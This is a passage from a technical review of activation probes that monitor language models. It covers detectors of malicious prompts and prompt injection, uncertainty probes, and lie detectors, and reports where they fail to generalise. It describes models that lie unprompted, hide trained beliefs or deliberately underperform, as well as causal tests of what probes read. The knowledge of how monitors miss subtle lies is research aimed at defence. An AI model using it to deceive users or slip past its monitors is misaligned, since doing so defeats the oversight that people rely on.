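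The added text helped less with new sources. It raised the average true positive rate on the seven mixed datasets from 38.9% to 47.2%, still about half the cross-validation figure. Typing errors lowered the original linear probe's rate on those datasets by only 3.5 points on average, but this doesn't show that the probe is robust, because a rate that is already low can't fall far. On AgentDojo, a set of attacks on AI agents, the rate fell from 0.5% to 0.1%.

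### What the probes had learned

Fomin's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training and used for testing. Across four models, these leave-one-dataset-out scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.92, while every cross-validation score was above 0.99.

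Most of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can predict the label by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from its activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. But Fomin did not establish that this shortcut caused the gap. In a probe built on sparse autoencoder features, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost more than half their weight when some dataset was left out, yet removing all 14 changed AUROC by only 0.001. Other features may have supplied the same shortcuts, or the gap may have another cause.

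Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, changed leave-one-dataset-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy the most, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that some of the information about harm lies along the directions that identify the dataset.

*False Sense of Security* gives more direct evidence of what such probes detect. Each probe was trained on one harmless dataset and one malicious one, and was at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same pair. On HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not in the training data, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of harmful requests.

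The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts, but only 0% to 17% after GPT-4o reworded the prompts. The probes had learned a style of request and a set of trigger words, so they also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

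This happened even though the models could tell the difference. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of them answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on four of the datasets.

That result suggests asking the model to make the judgement just before the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. They retrained the probe to read the end of the instruction and tested it on nine malicious or mixed datasets, holding each one out of training in turn. Average AUROC rose by 3.8 points on a Llama model, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model, which had little room to improve.

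An instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no meaning attached, improved AUROC on Llama almost as much. At a strict threshold the two instructions had opposite effects:

| Text after the message (Llama) | Average AUROC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.898 | 30.9% |
| Classify as A or B | 0.934 | 22.5% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.936 | 50.5% |

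A team that compared the instructions by AUROC could treat them as interchangeable and pick the wrong one, and the alarm would then catch fewer attacks than before. Even with the better instruction, the alarm misses about half of the malicious prompts.

### Uncertainty probes

The problem also affects uncertainty probes, which use a model's activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 of these probes, keeping the amount of training data fixed while making it less and less similar to the test data.

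Their measure, the prediction-rejection ratio, starts by discarding answers in order of the probe's uncertainty and tracking the average quality of those that remain. The area under that curve, A, gives

ratio = (A for the probe − A for random order) / (A for perfect order − A for random order)

A ratio of 1 means that the probe discards the worst answers first, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The baseline needs no probe: it is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. These are the results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, with the probe that held up best overall:

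| Training data for the probe | Probe | Output probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The probe beats the output-probability baseline only on the dataset it was trained on. Of the methods tested on short answers from two models, only two beat the baseline on new data, and both combined a probe with output probability. They scored 0.59 and 0.61 against the baseline's 0.57, on one model, under the mildest shift in data.

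Both the probe and the output-probability baseline do worse on long answers. The same probe's ratio fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12 on different tasks, but output probability was at chance, so it isn't a useful fallback there. The size of the drop also depends on how answers are graded. On short answers, the probe's ratio fell from 0.68 to 0.48 on different tasks when a language model did the grading, compared with 0.63 to 0.35 under the automatic score that Stacey and colleagues mainly used.

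Probes trained on each dataset separately still worked, so the activations still contained the information. But how the activations related to correctness changed between datasets.

Held-out scores were also a poor guide to design. Averaging the activations over the whole answer scored 0.58 on the home dataset and 0.25 on different tasks, while reading only the last token scored 0.57 and 0.09. Sim and Park report a similar pattern for unsafe prompts. On a random split, fitted linear boundaries had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.911 for directions computed from class averages. But the class averages held up more reliably on the hardest benchmarks when those were left out of training, so a team that selected by held-out score would have picked the less reliable design.

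### Probes that kept their advantage

Some probes do transfer. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), a model is given eight pairs of names and duties, then some distracting text, and must state the duty of one named item. A probe reads the duty from the model's activations. Disagreement between the probe and the model's answer predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did, by an average of 0.079 AUROC across 16 models.

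They then froze the probes for six models and changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of distracting text. The advantage stayed positive in all 18 cases and averaged 0.100 AUROC, compared with 0.120 for the same models without any change. With two changes at once, the advantage stayed positive on five models but turned negative on the sixth, at −0.081 and −0.149.

The task is artificial and stays the same throughout, so these shifts are milder than a move to a new dataset. The design may also explain the success, because the pairs are drawn at random in every trial, so no name predicts a duty and the training data lacks one obvious shortcut. The advantage is also limited. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, and across all 16 models the disagreement score did not clearly beat the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely its probability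 is spread.

A weakened probe can still be the best tool available. Fomin compared the leave-one-dataset-out probe with Llama Guard, Meta's text classifier for unsafe content, with both wrongly flagging 3% of harmless prompts. The probe caught 60% of injections hidden in emails, code and tables, while Llama Guard caught 27%. Llama Guard did better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97% to the probe's 64%.

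### Whether more varied training data solves the problem

Narrow training data may partly explain why these probes failed. In the uncertainty study, probes trained on several other datasets scored 0.46, while those trained on an equal amount of data from a single dataset for the same task scored 0.26. Malicious-prompt probes on Llama-3.1-8B detected 15% or 42% of AdvBench after training on one malicious dataset, and 91% after training on Fomin's larger collection.

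But the benefit does not keep growing. Fomin's study and *Latent Undertow* both tested linear probes on the same layer and token of Llama-3.1-8B, and 16 datasets appear in both in nearly the same form. Their leave-one-dataset-out accuracies can therefore be compared:

| Held-out dataset | Collection of 18 | Collection of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 42.8% | 43.0% |
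| LLMail (injections in emails) | 71.4% | 79.0% |
| BIPIA (injections in emails, code and tables) | 63.1% | 40.4% |
| OpenOrca (harmless instructions) | 98.0% | 60.9% |
| Plain average of the 16 shared datasets | 80.7% | 77.5% |

The researchers fitted the two probes somewhat differently, so the extra datasets may not have caused the declines. Still, adding 11 sources brought no overall gain, and the HarmBench result did not change. More sources help most when they break the link between the label and a confound. Another all-malicious dataset in a distinctive format gives the probe a new shortcut. Harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks would be more useful.

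### Shifts that nobody has collected

A leave-one-dataset-out test covers only the differences among the datasets in the collection. If several resemble each other, the score is too high, because a dataset similar to the held-out one is still in the training data. Fomin checked this by leaving out whole categories. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with both AdvBench and HarmBench left out. Accuracy on injections hidden in other content barely changed, from 62.3% to 61.6%.

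Public datasets may also all differ from real traffic in the same way. They could all be in English, for example, or all be shorter than the documents an agent reads at work. And the datasets are fixed, while an attacker who can see which prompts get through will keep rewriting their prompts. Fomin therefore also recommends attacking the probe.

An operator can partly test a frozen probe on real traffic before anyone has labelled an attack. If nearly all of the operator's users are harmless, the share of conversations the probe flags is close to its false positive rate. The linear probe flagged almost every harmless conversation in APIGen-MT, and an operator would notice a failure like that within the first hundred conversations.

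## Testing whether a lie detector responds to lying

Data from new sources can show that a probe fails without showing what it was responding to. To find that out, an analyst has to change one thing about the input and keep the rest fixed. Lie detectors need this test badly, because their training sets tend to bundle together five properties:

- The statement is false.
- The model believes that the statement is false.
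- Someone has instructed the model to lie.
- The model is playing a role.
- The model intends to mislead someone.

### Lies told with and without an instruction

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) compares lies a model told on instruction with lies it told unasked. Each prompt gives the model a job and an awkward fact, such as a data breach, and then a user asks a question that touches on that fact. Models rarely lie in this situation, so the researchers usually added an instruction to deceive the user. They removed the instruction before a second language model judged whether each answer was truthful or deceptive.

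The detectors are linear probes on the middle layer of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. On held-out answers, the AUROC was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one.

The researchers then scored the two kinds of lie separately, using the probability that a lie scores above the truthful answer to the same prompt. Comparing answers within a prompt matters because the prompts on which a model lies unasked are not a random sample. On instructed lies, every detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00. On spontaneous lies, the scores were near chance in most cases:

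| Text used to train the detector | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Answers from an existing dataset | 0.54 | 0.53 |

At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

The pooled score hid this because spontaneous lies were rare. They made up 271 of the 2,979 lies from the 8B model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70B model. If both kinds of lie are compared with the same truthful answers, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

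pooled AUROC = share instructed × AUROC on instructed lies + share spontaneous × AUROC on spontaneous lies

For the 70B model, one lie in 24 was spontaneous. A detector that ranked every instructed lie correctly and did no better than chance on the spontaneous ones would score

23/24 × 1.00 + 1/24 × 0.50 = 0.979

The same calculation for the 8B model gives 0.955. A detector could therefore have a pooled score of 0.98 without any ability to detect spontaneous lies. Reporting a separate score for each way of obtaining lies would reveal this failure.

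Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed are subtle. Many mislead by omission or euphemism, and several disclose the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer. In one case, a logistics system has let disguised explosives through a checkpoint, and both the "truthful" and "deceptive" answers admit this in nearly the same words. The detector gave the two answers almost equal scores, which seems reasonable.

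So the detector may respond to some trace that the instruction leaves in the answer, or it may respond to blatant lies, whether or not the model was instructed to tell them. These data can't distinguish the two explanations. An analyst could do so by testing the detector on flat denials that the model produced without instruction and subtle omissions that it produced on instruction.

### A grid of contrasting cases

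Before running the probe, it helps to write down what each explanation predicts for each case. Each column in this grid assumes the probe responds to only one property, and each entry is the score the probe would then give.

| What the model does | False statement | Believed false | Instruction to lie | Played role | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right capital of France | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
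| Repeats an outdated fact that it believes | High | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Names the wrong capital after an instruction to lie | High | High | High | Low | Unclear |
| Names the right capital despite an instruction to lie | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Says in the role of a flat-earther that the Earth is flat | High | High | Low | High | Unclear |
| Says in the same role that the Earth is round | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |
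| Denies, unasked, a data breach that it knows about | High | High | Low | Low | High |
| Reports only true good news and leaves out the breach | Low | Low | Low | Low | High |

No two columns are the same, so we can use the pattern of scores to distinguish the explanations. The sizes of the differences matter too when a probe responds to several properties at once, as a real probe may and as the mixed probe did in the earlier worked example. Suppose a probe gives the right capital a score of 0.1 with no instruction and 0.7 after an instruction to lie, and gives the wrong capital 0.9 after the same instruction. The instruction raised the score by 0.6, and the falsehood raised it by only another 0.2.

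Many training sets cover only part of this grid. One common method gives the model the same factual statement twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe reads the statement only up to a few words before its end, so the text it reads isn't enough to tell whether the statement is true. Only the prompt varies, and it combines an instruction with a role.

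In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes in this way on a Gemma model. The wording of the prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, but the result is equally consistent with probes that detect the instruction, because the training data never contain the intent without the instruction.

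### Role-play with the prompt held fixed

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests the role-play cases with 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each persona has about 100 yes-or-no questions on which its beliefs conflict with the facts. Three models answered every question correctly as an ordinary assistant and falsely in the role. The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because a false answer misinforms the user whatever role the model is playing.

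The researchers ran eight earlier probes on these answers. When each answer followed the prompt that produced it, most probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could get that score by recognising the persona prompt, which always came before a false answer. The researchers therefore reran the probes with both the true and the false answers placed after the persona prompt.

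A further test separated whether an answer is true from whether it follows instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The probe compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows five of the earlier probes and a new one.

| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Right answer breaks the formatting rule |
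|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

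The fifth probe shows why one controlled comparison isn't enough. Learning the prompt would not have helped it fit its training data, and its results barely changed when the prompt was held constant. But in the arithmetic test, it almost always ranked the wrong answer that followed instructions as the more truthful one. Honest answers in ordinary training data usually also follow instructions, so a probe can learn to detect either property.

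Even when the persona prompt is fixed, answers differ in more than their truth. After a prompt to play a flat-earther, the correct answer is less likely to occur and goes against the instructions. The researchers built separate tests for likelihood, obedience and agreement with a persona's private belief, and every earlier probe failed at least one of them.

The new probe's training data combined simple true and false statements with questions for which the prompt requires the wrong answer. In those questions, the true answer violates the prompt and is also unlikely, so the probe's perfect scores on the tests for likelihood and obedience are unsurprising. Its result on the personas is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. Some confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three separate tests but scored 0.171 when both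 answers followed the persona prompt, and nobody has identified the cause.

### Identical words, different knowledge

Another way to isolate a belief is to keep the model's words the same. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about hazardous science. The model has to say whether it knows the answer, and it lies if it denies knowing something it has been shown to know.

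Of the 139 lies from Llama 3.3 70B, 125 were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations. One direction, built from role-played characters who falsely claim ignorance, flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was detecting the wording of a denial.

Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Their three main directions built from role-play scored between 0.71 and 0.72, below the top of the usual range for 1,000 random directions, which was 0.733. Random directions probably score this high because the lies and the honest replies answer different questions, and the activations carry information about the question.

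A direction meant to track whether the model knows the answer did better. The researchers built it from questions that the model can answer and questions that nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on a Mistral model, where random directions reached 0.755. It was barely above the random range on a Qwen model and within it on a Gemma model, though the Gemma test had only 34 lies. Even the good results could reflect a difference in topic between the questions the model lied about and the others.

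### When nobody can label the examples

The two cases marked "unclear" in the grid are the ones that most lie-detection datasets contain. Smith and colleagues argue that these cases may have no settled answer for current models.

A model can make false statements by reflex. For example, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned to respond to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. One can test whether the behaviour is strategic by changing what the model or animal believes about its audience. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

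The model may also treat the prompt as fiction. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to have written such prompts, it very often named an AI researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

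A prompt may also change what the model believes instead of making it lie. When a prompt said that Gemini was Qwen, a different company's model, it was hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. With the MASK prompts, Gemini almost always gave its real identity again when told to stop role-playing. A researcher who labels the false answers from both kinds of prompt as lies is probably mixing sincere statements with insincere ones.

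Suppose a dataset labels 100 answers as lies, but in 40 of them the prompt had changed the model's belief, so the model was not lying. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 60 and appear to have a true positive rate of 60%. A detector that responds to prompts designed to produce false answers would flag all 100. The held-out score would favour the second detector. Splitting the data differently, even by leaving out a whole dataset, would not fix this if every dataset used the same labelling rule, because the training and test labels would contain the same error.

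Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem:

- **Detect any statement that the model believes is false.** This drops the need to establish intent, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes.
- **Take labels from the model's written reasoning.** A model that writes out its plan to deceive is easy to label. But all the labelled lies then come with such a plan, so a detector of the written plan would pass the test and miss any lie without one.
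- **Study agents doing real tasks.** An agent's actions can contradict its claims, which is better evidence of belief than conversation alone. But real tasks also offer more innocent explanations for suspicious behaviour.
- **Train on simple lies and hope that the detector generalises.** It might, but without confirmed examples of strategic deception nobody can check.

They also examine models deliberately trained to lie, and conclude that researchers must still establish what such a model believes.

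### Models whose beliefs were checked first

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) took up that last task. They surveyed seven families of existing models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. So they trained 13 new ones, starting from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. One type, for example, believes that the user is a woman, uses this belief when relevant, and denies it when asked.

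Cooney and colleagues kept an answer as a lie only if the model's reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, the models could have been repeating it without holding the belief. The researchers therefore gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief matters but nobody asks about it. For example, the French translation of "I went to the bakery" depends on the speaker's gender. Models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when built from the older Qwen model and 78% when built from the newer one. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

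The researchers then compared lies told on instruction with these trained lies, retraining the detectors for each model. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so 0.5 is chance. These are medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
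| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank trained lies equally well, but only the second probe's threshold still partly works. The first probe's failure is therefore partly due to poor calibration.

The drop could come from the training or from the kind of lie, since hiding a belief about the user differs from giving a false answer to a trivia question. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues tested the original models, without that training, by putting the gender secret in the prompt. The first probe and the classifier of unrelated answers were still near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that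 the training caused its drop.

A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the belief. They acknowledge that verifying lies is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection. A verified test set can therefore contain only lies that some other method can expose, which might exclude the lies that matter most for safety.

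How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues think a weak detector could still help as one of several tools in an audit. But it could not justify, for example, 95% confidence that a model has no hidden goal, which they consider far out of reach for current methods.

### Narrower targets and directions that transfer

If lying is several different things inside a model, a detector for one kind may be easier to build and to label than a general one. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by writing instructions for 16 types of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment, and training a probe for each. They tried the probes on ten datasets:

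| Probe | Average AUROC on ten datasets |
|---|---|
| General honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the problem would have looked solved under ordinary held-out testing.

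The 0.797 is too optimistic because the researchers picked the best type for each dataset after seeing the scores. When they chose the type using one half of a dataset, it also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also generated new data for each type of deception, and on that data the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases. Knowing the type in advance seems to help, but not reliably.

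In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson had to say whether Boeing had known about software faults before two fatal crashes. A general deception probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because honesty went against the role, while a probe for overt lies rated it as honest. A company worried about plain false statements would want the second probe, but it would have to settle on that goal before choosing a test set.

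Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, instead kept the training data and restricted which directions in the activations the probe could use. They trained on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and found the 100 directions along which the activations varied most. For each direction, a language model read the examples at the two extremes, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to carry over to other situations. The new probe used only the 19 highest-rated directions.

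The detector's AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on a dataset in which a model conceals insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on one in which a model deliberately underperforms. Choosing directions using labels from those datasets gave 0.929 and 0.832, so the method closed 78% of the gap in the first case and 25% in the second without using any target data.

The result comes from one model and one training set, and better transfer doesn't show what the probe detects. Smith and colleagues consider the label uncertain in the same insider-trading scenario, because the model is playing a trading bot with an elaborate persona and may not be trying to deceive anyone real. A probe that transfers from role-play to this scenario could be detecting the role-play rather than lying. Yoo and Skapars did not remove the chosen directions from the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

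## Intervening to test whether the model uses what a probe reads

Editing inputs can show which property a probe responds to, but the model may not use that property. To test whether it does, researchers have to edit the model's activations.

### Why a model may ignore what a probe can read

Each part of a model reads an activation h by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W. If Wv = 0 for some direction v, then W(h + v) = Wh, so whatever h contains along v has no effect on the result. A probe has its own weights, so it can still read what h contains along v.

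Such directions are common. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that each multilayer perceptron in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, computes 3,072 numbers and then uses a matrix to reduce them to 768. Changing the 3,072 numbers along at least 2,304 independent directions, three-quarters of the total, therefore has no effect on the perceptron's output.

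Probe accuracy doesn't show where a model uses the information a probe reads. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. A probe's weights can also mislead. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true-or-false probe into sparse autoencoder features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones the model used. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted without a penalty on large weights favour directions that have almost no effect on the model when edited. A penalty is therefore a sensible default for anyone planning to edit the model along a probe's direction.

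### Four tests

| Test | What the analyst does | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removes the direction from the activation | The behaviour depends on something in that direction |
| Sufficiency | Adds the direction, or restores it after removal | Changing the direction is enough to produce the behaviour |
| Interchange | Copies the direction's value from a run on another input | The direction carries a value that the model uses as the explanation predicts |
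| Specificity | Makes the same edit and measures unrelated behaviour | The effect is not general damage |

Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. If a model holds two copies of some information, removing just one may not change the output, even though adding the information to one copy may be enough to change it.

To remove a direction, the analyst subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

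h' = h − (h·v)v

The vector v has length 1, so we get it by dividing the probe's weights w by their length. If h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2, and the new activation is h' = h − 2v = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). It has no component along v, since h'·v = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

A sufficiency test adds a multiple of v, which raises the question of how much to add. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, shifts the activation until the probe gives roughly the value that would be correct for an edited input. It then compares the model's actions with those it takes on the real edited input. For a linear probe with total w·h + b and target t, the required shift is

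((t − w·h − b) / (w·w)) w

An edit should be specific, because a large enough edit will change almost any behaviour. For example, an edit meant to stop a model from refusing requests should not affect its arithmetic or grammar.

### Matched controls

Any edit can disturb a model, so the analyst should repeat each test with random directions. Each random edit should remove the same number of directions as the original edit and change the activation by about the same amount. With at least 20 random edits, the p-value from the formula for random networks can fall below 0.05.

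Giving every direction a length of 1 does not make the edits the same size. Projecting a unit direction v out of an activation h moves h by |h·v|, which depends on h. If h = (10, 0.1), removing the first coordinate changes h a hundred times as much as removing the second.

Random directions may still be too weak a control. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers and tested whether the explanations depended on the stored cue.

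In Llama-3.2-3B, a set of directions recovered the cue with an R² of 0.95. Removing the relevant direction moved the probabilities for the explanation's next token 0.28% as far as changing the cue did. This effect was small, but clearly larger than that of random directions drawn to resemble the model's activations. However, directions fitted the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the effect therefore had little to do with which option the cue named, and a random-direction control alone would not have shown this.

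One result, in Llama-3.2-1B, passed both controls. But the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the scrambled-label edit and twelve times as large as the random one, so size alone could explain why the result passed.

### Amnesic probing

The best-known removal experiment is in *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's last-layer activations, projected out the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

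BERT's word accuracy was 94% before any removal. All figures below except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
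| Broad part of speech | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction. They read detailed part of speech only slightly more accurately than the start of a phrase, yet removing the part-of-speech information lowered word prediction accuracy by 82 points, 44 more than removing the same number of random directions did.

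The first row shows why the random control is essential. Removing grammatical relations does severe damage, but it removes 738 of the activation's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions does almost as much.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to the model was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship, and their raw accuracies aren't directly comparable because some labels are much easier to guess. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence that a probe can score well on a property the model doesn't use, though only for this layer and task. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, its main training task, removing phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did.

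Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed too much information. They gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. Word accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations. It reached only 73.8% there, so removing grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other information too.

### How completely and selectively edits work

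Later work measured the edits themselves. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to choose a singular or plural verb. They edited the number of the subject ("boy") and used separately trained probes to measure two things:

- **Completeness:** how fully the edit changed or removed the subject's number.
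- **Selectivity:** how little the edit changed the number of the other noun ("keys"). This is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares real and random labels.

Both run from 0 to 1. Reliability is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). These are the results for the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
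| Switch singular and plural, linear method | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Switch singular and plural, three nonlinear methods | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Remove number by repeated projection | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Remove number by a second linear method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Amnesic probing uses repeated projection. For a property with two values, a completeness of 0.33 means that the checking probe still assigned a probability of about 83%, on average, to one of them, singular or plural. If the model can also use the information that remains, an analyst may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

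The probes used for checking may also be unreliable. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so these probes were not trained on activations that lack number. Switching number to the opposite value avoids this problem because it imitates a real alternative, such as "boys" for "boy".

No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods did best in layers 1 to 9, and the linear switch did best in layers 10 to 12. Even the best edit in the last layer changed what the probes read about the other noun, so some of its effect on the verb could have come from that change.

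A null result also needs evidence that the edit could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) first tested its steering method at the point where the model states its answer. Steering changed none of 400 answers there, so the study drew no conclusion from it. Copying the whole activation from another point in the model's reasoning changed the next answer mentioned in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% for a copy from a random point. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), steering did not make one of the models more truthful, but that model's rate of truthful answers was already zero, so the test could not have detected a decrease.

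### Interchange and distributed alignment search

An interchange uses two runs. The base run is the one being edited, and the source run supplies the new value. If the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1, then

h' = h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

An interchange intervention replaces the part of the base input's activation that lies along chosen directions with the matching part of the source input's activation, and leaves the rest unchanged. The analyst needs an explanation precise enough to predict the model's output after this swap. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the edited model gives the predicted output.

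A small network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, can be worked by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer yes only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

n₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

n₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs yes if n₁ + n₂ is above 1.8. The proposed explanation is that it keeps the two inputs separate and then checks that both are 1.

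With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the activations are (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28). If we copy the first input from the source, the explanation predicts a yes, because both inputs would then be 1.

Suppose we guess that the first neuron holds the first input. Copying it gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network answers no and the prediction fails. Now let R be the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The difference between the activations is also (0.94, 0.34), so Rᵀ(h_source − h_base) = 0.94² + 0.34² = 1. The edited activation is

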